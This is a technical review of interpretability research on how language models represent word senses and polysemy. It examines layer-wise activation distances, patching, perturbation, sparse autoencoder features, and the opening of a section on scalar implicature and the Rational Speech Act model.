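Dictionary senses still capture something about how people understand words. Trott and Bergen wrote four short sentences for each word, such as "He saw a fruit bat", "a furry bat", "a wooden bat" and "a baseball bat", and asked 77 students how related the word's meanings were in each pair of sentences. On a scale from 0 to 4, the median rating was 4 for uses with the same dictionary sense, 2 for different senses of a polysemous word and 0 for homonyms. The dictionary categories alone explained 66% of the variation in the average ratings. Adding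 distances between activations from the older models BERT and ELMo raised this to 71%. The students' judgements therefore roughly followed the dictionary categories, with smaller differences within each category.

A score against WordNet hides those smaller differences. In *Sense Representations Are Inducible Interfaces*, Cruz and Aji (2026) added trainable "sense vectors" to a small language model without using WordNet labels, then used the vectors to match words in context to WordNet definitions. The method scored 64.95, about the same as always choosing the first sense WordNet lists (65.2). Some of the errors may arise because the vectors divide meanings differently from WordNet, since they are continuous directions that weren't designed as dictionary entries. For "article", different vectors lay near words for journalism, legal rulings and topics of discussion. The score doesn't show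 how many errors come from such differences and how many from confusing two meanings.

### Following a word through the layers

One way to avoid choosing among fine-grained senses is to use pairs of sentences in which a word's meaning clearly differs, and measure how far apart the word's activations are. *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs* (Scott, Pat and Liesaputra, 2026) does this at every layer of GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28 layers) and Qwen2.5-32B (64 layers). It uses 190 pairs for homonyms and 97 for words that have acquired a newer meaning, such as "mouse" and "cloud". Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the sentences and the researchers edited them.

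Their first measure is *cosine distance*, which depends only on the angle between two activations:

d(h_A, h_B) = 1 − (h_A · h_B) / (‖h_A‖ ‖h_B‖)

It is 0 when the two vectors point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they are opposite.

The second measure concerns what the model would say next. Normally a model turns only its last layer's activation into a score for every token in its vocabulary, by multiplying it by an output matrix. The *logit lens* applies the same matrix to an earlier layer's activation, as though the model had stopped there. The scores are called logits, and a standard formula converts them into probabilities. Scott and colleagues compared the probabilities P and Q from the two sentences using the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*:

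D(P ‖ Q) = Σ_i P_i log(P_i / Q_i)

This value is 0 if the predictions are identical and grows as they become more different. The early-layer values are the least reliable, because early activations may not be in a form the output matrix can decode.

They then patched the word's activation from one sentence into the other, one layer at a time, and counted how many of the model's ten most likely next tokens matched those for the source sentence. The table gives the results for homonyms. Distances are means for GPT-2 and medians for the other two models, and the patching ranges cover both patching directions.

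| Model | Cosine distance: early, middle, late layers | Share of top ten tokens matching the source after patching: early, middle, late layers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.069, 0.215, 0.167 | 0.34, 0.77–0.79, 0.96–0.97 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48, 0.55, 0.48 | 0.28–0.34, 0.73–0.78, 0.95–0.96 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38, 0.63, 0.42 | 0.23–0.24, 0.66–0.69, 0.95 |

In all three models, the two uses were furthest apart in the middle layers and then moved partly back together, but the predictions kept diverging. In GPT-2, the average KL divergence rose from 2.08 in the early layers to 10.70 and then 16.45. Some values for Llama and Qwen were infinite, so Scott and colleagues ranked the values, and the ranks also rose from each group of layers to the next. The words with newer meanings followed nearly the same pattern as the homonyms.

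Scott and colleagues conclude that the late layers still distinguish the senses, but in a form that cosine distance captures poorly. They also write that the predictions differ most exactly where the activations differ least. This overstates their results, because GPT-2's distance is more than twice as large in the late layers as in the early ones, and Qwen's rises again in the last layer.

### Why the two measures can disagree

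Cosine distance can shrink without any loss of information. If the activations for two senses are (1, 0) and (0, 1), they are at right angles and their distance is 1. Appending a third number, 10, to both gives (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10), which have a distance of about 0.01, yet a probe could still separate the senses perfectly using the first two numbers. Real activations contain a few very large numbers that dominate the calculation, and activations for unrelated words often point in similar directions. Researchers can correct for this by subtracting the typical distance between unrelated words. Scott and colleagues didn't, arguing that in models of this type unrelated words are closest together in the middle layers, where the two senses were furthest apart.

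KL divergence has the opposite weakness, because it can grow just from the model becoming more confident. With a vocabulary of two tokens and logits of (1, 0) in one sentence and (0, 1) in the other, the KL divergence is 0.46. If every logit becomes five times larger, it rises to 4.9, although the cosine distance between the logits stays at 1. Scott and colleagues trace their infinite values to almost certain predictions, so increasing confidence probably accounts for some of the late rise.

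### Do the sentence pairs isolate the sense?

Scott and colleagues kept a pair only if the model's predictions for the two sentences already differed, with a KL divergence above 0.5 for the logit lens and above 1.0 for patching. For patching, the two lists of likely next tokens also had to overlap by less than 40%. The large differences in the final predictions therefore result partly from this filter. This is less of a concern for the logit lens, where 156 to 167 of the 190 homonym pairs passed, and the filter can't explain why the activations moved back together. But the results cover only pairs that a model tells apart, so they don't measure how often it fails to.

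The sentences are a bigger problem. One pair is "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs". All three models read from left to right, so each model's activations at "pen" are the same in both sentences at every layer. Another pair is "The bank of the river was muddy" and "I need to go to the bank to deposit money". Here the activations at "bank" differ, but in the first sentence the model has read only "The bank" at that point, so the difference can't come from the mention of a river.

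Many pairs also differ in grammar. In "The metal can holds tomato soup" and "Yes I can help you now", different words follow "can" because it is a noun in the first sentence and an auxiliary verb in the second. A model could therefore separate the two uses by grammar alone, without representing what a tin is.

As one control for such differences, Scott and colleagues took pairs of sentences that use the same words in a different order, such as "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat", and measured the distance between the two activations at "cat". In Llama, the only model they tested this way, the median distances were 0.113, 0.223 and 0.190 in the early, middle and late layers, compared with 0.483, 0.546 and 0.482 for homonyms. Changing a word's position and grammatical role is therefore not enough to produce distances as large as the homonyms'. However, the homonym sentences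 share few words, unlike the reordered ones, so their larger distances could come from the surrounding words rather than the different senses. A better comparison would be two unrelated sentences that use "bank" in the same sense.

The control also weakens the main finding, because its distances rise and fall too. They drop by 15% from the middle layers to the late ones, compared with 12% for the homonyms, even though "cat" means the same thing throughout. At least in Llama, the late convergence may happen to words in general.

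Patching doesn't depend on distances, but its late-layer results don't settle the matter. A left-to-right model computes its prediction after a word from that word's final activation, so if a researcher replaces the activation near the end and reads the prediction at the same word, the prediction has to follow. Scott and colleagues don't specify where they read the prediction, but the 95% figures only make sense if it was at the patched word, because a change made in the last layers has almost no chance to affect later words. The late result thus confirms that the activations still contain whatever makes the predictions differ, which could be grammar or topic as well as sense. The middle-layer figures are more informative because about 70% to 80% of the model's top tokens followed the patch even though the model still had many layers in which to draw on the original sentence.

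### Scoring a model against human judgements

Trott and Bergen's "bat" sentences avoid most of these problems. The four sentences for a word are nearly identical, the part of speech never changes, and there are same-sense pairs for comparison. In BERT and ELMo, uses with the same sense were closer together than uses with different senses. But cosine distances from the two models together explained only 37% of the variation in human ratings, while dictionary categories explained 66%. Same-sense uses were less related by cosine distance than people judged them to be, and homonyms were more related.

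The models also barely distinguished homonyms from polysemous words. *Contextualized Word Embeddings Encode Aspects of Human-Like Word Sense Knowledge* (Nair, Srinivasan and Meylan, 2020) reports better results with BERT. The distances between BERT's representations of WordNet senses correlated with how people arranged those senses by relatedness. Trott and Bergen suggest that the results differed because of the sentences used. Nair and colleagues used natural text, which offers many clues to a word's sense, while the "bat" sentences offer only a one-word clue.

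Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, used the same ratings to study when this ability appears during training. They tested Pythia, a family of models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters whose developers released copies saved at many points in training. They kept only the 504 pairs in which the ambiguous word is a noun, because in those the clue comes before the word, as in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". At each layer they calculated how much of the variation in human ratings the cosine distances explained. The best layer explained 15% in the smallest model and 59.8% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model, compared with 64% for agreement among people. Much of the improvement came in sudden jumps after about 1,000 and 2,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

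Rivière and Trott then looked for the parts of the model responsible. An *attention head* is a component that determines which earlier tokens a token draws information from. In the 14-million-parameter model, two heads in the third layer began to attend from "lamb" to "marinated" at about the time the scores jumped. To test whether these heads were responding to the clue itself or only to its position, they inserted "kind of" between the clue and the noun. One head switched to "of", so it had mostly been attending to the previous word. The other kept attending to the clue, but generally not when the clue was a verb, as in "He swung the bat". The 410-million-parameter model had several heads that passed all these tests.

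Disabling the larger model's more reliable heads had less effect, however. In the small model, disabling the two heads lowered the score by about 21 percentage points more than disabling two other heads in the same layer. In the larger model, the difference was tiny on average and absent in the best layer. Other heads may do the same work, which would be another case of a network compensating for a missing part. We also don't know whether the heads have anything to do with ambiguity, because they might attend to "marinated" just as strongly in "marinated pork".

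### Testing what a change to the model spreads to

Rozner and Shain (2026), in *Perturbation*, avoid measuring activations altogether. They reason that if a model uses one representation for all the animal uses of "duck", damaging it in one sentence should affect the others. So they train the model briefly, usually for one to five steps, to prefer the made-up word "glam" to "duck" in a single sentence such as "A duck quacks". Then they check which other sentences the change has spread to. For a new sentence, let p be the probability of a word before this training and p′ the probability after it. The spread is

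R = log [ (p′(glam) / p(glam)) × (p(duck) / p′(duck)) ]

If "glam" becomes 20 times as likely and "duck" half as likely, R is log 40, or about 3.7. If neither changes, R is 0. The animal sense should give high values in "The duck led her ducklings" and low values in a sentence about ducking under a beam.

Rozner and Shain tested the method on CoarseWSD-20, a set of Wikipedia sentences for 20 nouns with two to five clearly different senses each. They scored it by *AUC*, which is the chance that a pair of uses with the same sense gets a higher value than a pair with different senses, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For "square", which can be a shape, a company, a place in a town or a number such as 9, perturbing the model ModernBERT-large gave an AUC of 0.94. Cosine similarity in its last layer gave 0.87. Averages over all 20 words were less one-sided:

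| Model | Perturbation | Cosine, best layer | Cosine, last layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ModernBERT-base | 0.829 | 0.755 | 0.738 |
| ModernBERT-large | 0.871 | 0.801 | 0.769 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.811 | 0.798 | 0.759 |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.845 | 0.889 | 0.816 |
| GPT-BERT | 0.692 | 0.713 | 0.693 |

Perturbation scored only 0.50 to 0.56 on untrained copies of the models. This is an advantage over probes, which can do well on random networks. Perturbation also comes closer to capturing use than a distance does, because it measures how a change affects the model's predictions.

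Rozner and Shain call the method unsupervised because it trains on one unlabelled sentence, but they chose the learning rate and number of steps by checking which settings best separated known classes in other sentences. A change might also spread by topic instead of sense, because Wikipedia sentences about a company called Square share much more than the meaning of one word. Sentence pairs like Trott and Bergen's would help to tell the two explanations apart. The word-sense test needs models that read in both directions, since the clue to a word's sense often follows the word, so these results don't cover left-to-right models like the ones Scott and colleagues studied. Perturbation also doesn't show where in the network a sense is encoded.

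### Choosing the layer and the measure

Scott and colleagues suggest taking activations from the middle layers to preserve sense distinctions. *Technical Manual for a Toolkit for Measuring Contextual Individuation* (Marques, Heitmann and colleagues, 2026) more cautiously recommends reporting every layer. It cites work on Llama-2 in which information about word meaning peaked around layers 6 to 8 of 32. But in Pythia-410M, the last layer, 24, best matched human judgements.

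These results don't necessarily conflict, because the studies measured different things. Scott and colleagues measured how far apart two different senses are. A layer could score highly on that by spreading out all uses of a word, including those with the same meaning. Rivière and Trott's score penalises this, because it also requires same-sense uses to stay close together. The unit of analysis also matters. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) reports that 18% to 32% of the active sparse-autoencoder features in each layer of GPT-2 don't distinguish senses of the same word.

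In RoBERTa-large, the choice of layer reverses the ranking of the methods. Perturbation scores 0.845 at separating senses, which is better than cosine similarity at the last layer (0.816) but worse than cosine similarity at its best layer (0.889). Picking the best layer gives cosine similarity an unfair advantage, since Rozner and Shain picked it using the same sense labels that they scored it on. To compare the methods fairly, a researcher would have to choose the layer on one set of words and report the score on another.

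## Do the features extracted from a model track meanings or word forms?

Suppose one of the numbers in a model's activations is high at "bank" both in sentences about rivers and in sentences about loans. The model may have run short of space and stored two unrelated ideas in one place, or the number may just respond to the word "bank", whatever it means. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders, a common tool for extracting units of meaning from a model, to deal with the first case, and it isn't obvious that they help with the second.

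### More features than neurons

*Polysemy* is a property of words, and the interpretability papers use the term loosely enough to include homonyms like "bank". *Polysemanticity* describes neurons (the numbers that a layer computes) that each respond to several apparently unrelated things, such as recipes and legal citations.

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated it in small networks. A network in superposition stores more features than it has neurons. Each feature has its own direction in activation space, and the directions overlap slightly.

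Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, illustrate this with colours. Let red be (1, 0), green (−1/2, √3/2) and blue (−1/2, −√3/2). Two numbers then represent three colours, and each number depends on more than one colour. But different mixtures can give the same vector. A dark red made only of one-third red gives (1/3, 0). A salmon made of full red, two-thirds green and two-thirds blue also gives (1/3, 0), because 1 − 1/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. If no more than two colours ever occur together, the salmon can't arise, and (1/3, 0) can only be dark red.

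Superposition works when features are *sparse*, meaning that few are active at once. Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to store five features in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each was absent 80% of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. The number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces can hold far more features.

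Superposition therefore predicts polysemantic neurons, but a neuron that responds to sentences about both kinds of bank isn't good evidence for superposition. Both kinds of sentence contain the word "bank", and a neuron that detected only that word would respond in the same way without compressing anything.

### How a sparse autoencoder splits an activation

If activations are sums of a few feature directions, we should be able to recover those directions. *Linear Algebraic Structure of Word Senses, with Applications to Polysemy* (2016) tried this on older models that gave each word a single vector for all its uses. It decomposed each vector into a sum of a few "atoms of discourse" from a learned list. For "tie", the main atoms lay near words for clothing and for competition records, so the method recovered something like two senses.

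A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does the same for activations, which change with context. It is a network with one wide hidden layer. Given an activation x, it computes the strength of each feature and then rebuilds x from them:

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = b_dec + Σ_i f_i(x) d_i

Here f_i(x) is the strength of feature i and d_i is its direction. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so a feature is either off or positive. The matrix W_enc and the vectors b_enc and b_dec are learned in training along with the directions. Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders through the Representation of Polysemous Words*, usually gave their SAEs 24,576 features for activations of 768 numbers. Training minimises

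L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ_i f_i(x)

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction. The second penalises the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero, and λ sets the balance between the two.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is trained to reconstruct activations accurately and sparsely, and neither term in its loss refers to meaning. An SAE that split activations by spelling would get a low loss if spelling allowed such a reconstruction. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* (Grindrod, 2026) compares this to printing every English word on its own sheet of paper and cutting each sheet into ten columns. Many columns would recur, and one could rebuild the words from them, but the columns would be parts of printed shapes, not of meanings. The analogy shows only that successful reconstruction doesn't establish that features track meanings. Grindrod accepts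 that people's ability to interpret many SAE features is some evidence that the features are more than slices like these columns.

The penalty may even favour word forms. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, prove this for a simplified case in which a behaviour comes with a fixed verbal cue but otherwise varies a lot. Suppose the cue contributes 1 along a single direction and the rest contributes 0.1 along each of 100 other directions, so that both have a total squared size of 1. If the SAE's features are exactly these directions, minimising the loss lowers every strength by λ/2, stopping at zero. With λ = 0.4, the cue's strength falls to 0.8 and the other 100 fall to zero.

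A real SAE can learn other directions, so this shows only that a bias is possible. In experiments, Ma and colleagues picked out features that were more active on written-out reasoning than on other text, then inserted a few of the words most associated with each feature into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the features.

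Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, estimated how common meaning-like features are in an SAE trained on single-token activations from a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model. They sampled 1,000 features and had another language model read ten passages that strongly activated each feature. A feature passed if a shared concept or function explained at least six of the passages and no surface rule, such as a fixed phrase, was sufficient. The pass rate was 17.2%, compared with 34.8% for an SAE trained on activations averaged over 32 to 512 tokens.

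The other 83% aren't all word detectors, because a feature also failed if the judge found no rule at all. But the averaged version also depended much less on wording in a second test. After the researchers removed giveaway words like "wait" from passages in which someone revises a plan, it recognised 66% of the passages, compared with under 5% for the single-token SAEs. The test particularly disadvantaged the single-token SAEs, because the researchers also removed the words that had activated those SAEs most.

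### Scoring features on pairs of sentences

Minegishi and colleagues tested word senses directly with PS-Eval, a benchmark that draws on the Word-in-Context dataset, which Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados introduced in *WiC* (2018). Each item contains two sentences that share a word, along with a label for whether the word has the same meaning in both. For example, "space" in "The space between his teeth" counts as having a different meaning from "space" in "The astronauts walked in outer space without a tether", but the same meaning as in "They stopped at an open space in the jungle".

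PS-Eval has 1,112 such pairs, half of each kind, with words that GPT-2 Small treats as single tokens. For each pair, the researchers find the SAE feature with the highest activation at the word in each sentence. The SAE passes if the top feature is the same when the meaning is the same and different when the meaning is different. A publicly available SAE for GPT-2 Small gave roughly these counts, calculated from its published rates:

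| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same top feature | 523 | 345 |
| Different top feature | 33 | 211 |

It was right on 66% of pairs, but most of its successes came from pairs with the same meaning. When the meaning differed, the top feature stayed the same 62% of the time. Public SAEs for two other models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, were right on 51% and 52% of pairs, which is about chance.

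Minegishi and colleagues also trained their own SAEs to compare designs. TopK keeps only the k strongest features, and JumpReLU sets every feature below a threshold to zero. Other researchers had introduced both to get more accurate reconstructions from fewer active features. The comparison uses the F1 score, which combines *precision* (the share of pairs with the same top feature that have the same meaning) and *recall* (the share of pairs with the same meaning that have the same top feature):

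F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

| Design | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU | 0.762 | 0.751 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.001 | 0.667 | 0.620 |
| JumpReLU, threshold 0.0001 | 0.659 | 0.614 |
| TopK, k = 384 | 0.655 | 0.599 |
| TopK, k = 192 | 0.617 | 0.632 |
| TopK, k = 96 | 0.649 | 0.620 |

Plain ReLU scored highest at both layers, so designs that improve reconstruction and sparsity don't necessarily separate senses better. An SAE with the same top feature for every sentence would have a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.667. No version of TopK or JumpReLU scored higher than that.

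However, F1 leaves out the bottom right cell of the matrix, which counts the pairs where the SAE correctly separates two meanings. At layer 4, TopK with k = 384 had a precision of 0.69 and a recall of 0.62. These figures imply that it gave different top features to about 73% of the pairs with different meanings and was right on about 67% of all pairs. It lost points mainly for separating uses with the same meaning, and would be much closer to ReLU on accuracy. None of these SAEs was very sparse. The ReLU version averaged 531 active features for an activation of 768 numbers, so the ranking might change for SAEs with only a few dozen active features.

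The same caution applies to the paper's finding that attention helps to distinguish senses more than other parts of a layer do. That finding rests on *specificity*, the share of different-meaning pairs whose top features differ, which was highest for SAEs trained on the output of attention. But Minegishi and colleagues calculate that an SAE with randomly chosen features would have a specificity of almost 1, because its top features would almost never match. The attention SAE also had a lower F1 than the others, as one would expect if its top feature changed easily between any two sentences.

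### What the top feature leaves out

Judging an SAE by one feature per word assumes that this feature carries the word's meaning, and Minegishi and colleagues acknowledge that it may not. Grindrod used an SAE for a one-layer model to look up the features active at "growing" in a line from *Moby-Dick*, "Whenever I find myself growing grim about the mouth". Of the four that stood out, one responded to forms of "grow" and reached 45% of its maximum activation. The other three reached 8% to 15% and responded to words ending in "-ing", words that predict "me" or "myself", and verbs involving the body.

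If "bank" works like this, its top feature in every sentence will be the one for the word "bank", and a weaker feature will indicate whether it means a riverbank or a lender. PS-Eval would count this as a failure to separate the senses, even though the SAE had separated them.

The opposite error also occurs, in which a pair passes PS-Eval even though a top feature tracks word form. To check that top features carry meanings, Minegishi and colleagues listed the tokens that each one makes more likely. For "space" the lists look convincing, with "flight" and "gravity" for the astronauts and "occupied" and "vacated" for the gap between teeth. For "ball" in the sense of a dance, the list begins "oons", "istics", "oon", "antine" and "park". These tokens complete "balloons", "ballistics", "balloon", "Ballantine" and "ballpark", so the feature seems to track the letters b-a-l-l, although Minegishi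 and colleagues take "park" to fit a social gathering. The pair still passes because the other sentence, about a ball rolling into a pocket, has a different top feature.

Minegishi and colleagues suggest that future work compare all the active features instead of relying on the top one. They found that whole sets of SAE features differed more between two senses of a word than the original activations did. But sparse vectors tend to differ more in general, so the result should be compared with pairs where the word's meaning stays the same.

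### Same word or same meaning?

In *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, Ait Hou and Hwa compare the effects of word form and meaning on neuron activations. They pair sentences in four ways, depending on whether the target words share a form and whether they share a meaning. For example, "bank" the lender can be paired with another use of "bank" the lender, with "bank" the riverside, with a synonym of the lender sense, or with an unrelated word. They measure the cosine similarity between the neurons' activations at the two target words.

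Ait Hou and Hwa used sentences from SemCor, a collection of mostly 1960s text in which annotators tagged words with WordNet senses. They chose 407 nouns and verbs, each with two senses far apart in WordNet, and tested nine models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters. In all nine, activations were more similar for the same word used in different senses than for different words used in the same sense.

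They summarise the difference as a *lexical contribution ratio*:

R = (same word, different sense − different word, same sense) / (same word, same sense − different word, different sense)

Each phrase stands for the average similarity in that condition. In Llama-2-70B, the averages in the numerator were 0.117 and 0.076, a difference of 0.041. The ratio was 0.45, so the denominator must have been about 0.09.

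If sharing a form adds an amount a to the similarity and sharing a meaning adds b, the ratio is (a − b)/(a + b). For Llama-2-70B, a is about 0.066 and b is about 0.025, so form contributes roughly 2.6 times as much as meaning. The resulting ratio of 0.45 doesn't mean that form accounts for 45% of the similarity, since a ratio of 0 would mean that form and meaning contribute equally.

This calculation assumes that the two contributions add up. Ait Hou and Hwa report that the departure from additivity was below 0.04 in every model, which they consider small, but a departure of nearly 0.04 would be large in Llama-2-70B, where the whole range is only 0.09. Seven of the nine models also process text from left to right, so their representation of a word can't reflect clues that come after it, which makes different senses look more alike. This can't fully explain why the ratio stayed above zero,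 because it also did so in BERT and ELECTRA, which process text in both directions.

### Features and neurons that ignore the sense

Ait Hou and Hwa then looked at SAE features. They call a feature *sense-blind* for a word if it fires for both senses and its average activations for the two differ by less than half a standard deviation. Between 18% and 36% of the features active for a word were sense-blind, depending on the layer and the model (GPT-2 or Pythia-410M). In GPT-2, an SAE with four times as many features had a higher share of sense-blind features than the smaller one at four of the five layers tested.

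These features don't distinguish between senses of a word, but this isn't always a fault. Grindrod's feature for words ending in "-ing", for example, should respond equally to "growing" in "a growing child" and in "a growing debt".

Ait Hou and Hwa give the example of feature 5132, from a GPT-2 SAE at layer 8, which is sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance". They conclude that it encodes word form, but this is probably wrong, because "foot" and "church" don't share a form. According to its automatic label, the feature responds to intensifying words about sound or scale. That is clearly wrong too, because the feature is active on nearly half of all inputs (47.5%). Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found that features that fire this often tend to track things like position in the text, part of speech or how certain the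 next word is. Feature 5132 may well be one of these.

Ait Hou and Hwa apply the same measure to individual neurons. A neuron is *sense-blind* if the difference is under half a standard deviation and its activation is above the median, and *sense-selective* if the difference is over two standard deviations. Fewer than 1% of neurons in GPT-2 were sense-selective. To test whether the distinction affects the model's behaviour, they replaced the activations of 142 neurons from each group with their averages, for 53 words. The table shows the change in *perplexity*, a measure of how badly the model predicts text, on sentences with each sense. Specificity is the gap between the two changes.

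| Neurons ablated | Specificity | Change, sense A | Change, sense B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.32 | −0.64 | −0.32 |
| Sense-blind | 0.24 | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Selective for sense A | 0.66 | +0.55 | −0.10 |
| Selective for sense B | 2.52 | +0.10 | +2.62 |

The paper reports that ablating selective neurons is 6.6 times as specific as ablating sense-blind ones. This ratio is the average specificity for the two senses (0.66 for sense A and 2.52 for sense B) divided by 0.24, the specificity for sense-blind neurons. Random neurons are a better baseline, and ablating selective neurons is about 5 times as specific as ablating random ones. Most of this difference comes from sense B. For sense A, the ratio is only 2, and ablating random neurons changed the perplexity on sense A more (0.64) than ablating the neurons selective for it (0.55). The table therefore supports a specific effect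 for sense B but leaves sense A uncertain.

Sense-blind neurons may still carry information about the sense. In a separate test on 20 nouns, a classifier that used only the less selective neurons identified the sense 83.6% of the time, compared with 89.8% for the most selective quarter and 88.3% for all neurons. Some of its accuracy may come from guessing each noun's most common sense. But many neurons whose activations each differ slightly between two senses can distinguish them well when combined, and the same could be true of SAE features.

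### Is the overlap inherited from the input?

A word starts with the same vector in every sentence, so some similarity between its uses is inevitable. Ait Hou and Hwa argue that this doesn't fully explain the similarity they measured. As a control, they calculate the ratio for the starting vectors alone, and say that a higher ratio in the layers indicates that the overlap isn't simply inherited from the input. The starting vectors' ratio was between 0.71 and 0.89 in the eight models they checked, six of which are in the table.

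| Model | Starting vectors | First layer | Lowest layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 Small | 0.713 | 0.735 | 0.290 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.720 | 0.751 | 0.270 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.891 | 0.913 | 0.288 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.815 | 0.911 | 0.250 |
| BERT-base | 0.778 | 0.662 | 0.209 |
| ELECTRA-base | 0.727 | 0.686 | 0.250 |

GPT-2 Small passes this test only in its first layer, by just 0.022, and its score falls to 0.629 in the second. The other left-to-right models in the table also pass in the first layer and then drop below the starting vectors, while BERT and ELECTRA never pass. By the paper's criterion, then, the control fails in almost every layer.

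Even the first-layer result is weak evidence that the model amplifies word form. Two uses of the same word form have identical starting vectors, so their similarity is 1 whether or not the sense is the same. The ratio for starting vectors therefore reduces to

R = (1 − similarity of synonyms) / (1 − similarity of unrelated words)

If synonyms had a similarity of 0.40 and unrelated words 0.16, the ratio would be (1 − 0.40)/(1 − 0.16), or about 0.71. It is below 1 only because synonyms start out more alike than unrelated words. A first layer that made synonyms less alike would raise the ratio without adding any information about the word's form.

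The simplest explanation of these figures is that word form is present in the input and the layers gradually add information about context, so word form's share shrinks. The figures don't prove this, since a layer could also discard the word's identity and compute it again. Comparing each model with randomised copies, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends, would help show how much of the overlap comes from training.

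The paper's main argument still holds because it doesn't depend on the control. If neurons respond to both senses of "bank" because the word's starting vector is still present, they aren't compressing two unrelated concepts and so aren't evidence of superposition. But the figures don't support the further claim that the layers strengthen the effect of word form.

### Correcting for word form takes sense labels

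Ait Hou and Hwa propose identifying the neurons that respond most consistently and specifically to a given word, then lowering their polysemanticity scores by an amount proportional to the ratio R. On average across GPT-2's layers, this correction reclassifies 10.4% of the neurons that the standard score flags as polysemantic.

Finding the word-detecting neurons requires only the words themselves, but calculating R also requires knowing which uses share a sense. That information comes from WordNet, whose sense divisions are disputed. Choosing senses that are far apart avoids the hardest cases but leaves out the closely related meanings that make up most polysemy.

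PS-Eval depends on the same source less visibly, through the Word-in-Context dataset. *Word Usage Similarity Estimation with Sentence Representations and Automatic Substitutes* (2019) reports that the dataset's creators assigned its labels automatically from WordNet and similar resources, after excluding WordNet senses that were very close in meaning. The task itself gives a model no list of senses, so *WiC is Not WSD* (2026) points out that how finely to distinguish them is implicit in the examples and in annotators' judgements. An SAE that divided a word's uses in some other reasonable way would lose points on PS-Eval, and its features would appear to ignore meaning.

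Ait Hou and Hwa also tried to avoid using the labels. They first found the directions in which words differ most from their WordNet synonyms. Removing 20 of these directions lowered GPT-2's average ratio from 0.65 to 0.41. They then replaced the synonyms with the words that had the closest starting vectors, which requires no dictionary. The resulting directions overlapped with the original ones by 0.19 to 0.25, on a scale where random directions score 0.026 and identical ones score 1. Checking whether the new directions remove word form without also removing meaning would still require sense labels.

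## How can pragmatic inference be located inside a model?

A listener who hears "Some of the students passed" has to infer "not all", because no word in the sentence means that. *Pragmatics* is the study of how people get from a speaker's words to what the speaker conveys in a particular context. Researchers looking for such an inference inside a model don't have a particular word to look at, as they do with the senses of "bank", so they compare inputs that call for the inference with inputs that don't. But the two sets usually also differ in other ways, such as wording, topic or correct answer, and any of these could cause a difference in the activations.

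### How "some" comes to mean "not all"

The philosopher Paul Grice explained implicature by assuming that conversations are cooperative. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes, his Cooperative Principle asks speakers to contribute what the purpose of the conversation requires, and a more specific maxim asks them to be as informative as necessary. Degen (2023), in *The Rational Speech Act Framework*, sets out the standard reasoning for "some". For a teacher who says "Some of the students passed", it goes like this:

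1. The teacher said "some", although "all" would have been relevant and more informative.
2. If the teacher had known that all the students passed, the teacher would have said so.
3. The teacher knows all the results.
4. So not all the students passed.

The inference from "some" to "not all" fails if one of its premises is false. One premise is that a teacher who says "Some of the students passed" knows all the results, which isn't true if the teacher has marked only half the papers. The sentence also suggests "not all" more strongly in reply to "Did all the students pass?" than in reply to "Did any students pass?"

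Cho and Kim (2024), in *Pragmatic inference of scalar implicature by LLMs*, looked for the inference from "some" to "not all" in two older models, BERT and GPT-2. They compared sentences like "Some information should be secret" with versions that began "Not all" and "Possibly all". The activations for the "some" sentence were closer to those for the "not all" version in 170 of 198 cases for BERT and 145 for GPT-2. But this may only show that the models' vectors for "some" are more like those for "not" than those for "possibly", which wouldn't require any inference.

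### A partial specification

The *Rational Speech Act* model turns Grice's reasoning into arithmetic. It starts with an imaginary listener who takes everything literally, adds a speaker who chooses words with that listener in mind, and ends with a listener who reasons about the speaker. Let m be a possible state of the world and u an utterance:

L₀(m | u) ∝ 1 if u is true in m, and 0 otherwise

S(u | m) ∝ exp(α [ln L₀(m | u) − cost(u)])

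L₁(m | u) ∝ S(u | m) P(m)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", P(m) is the probability of the state before anyone speaks, and cost(u) is a penalty for long or awkward utterances. The *rationality* α sets how strongly the speaker prefers the most useful utterance.

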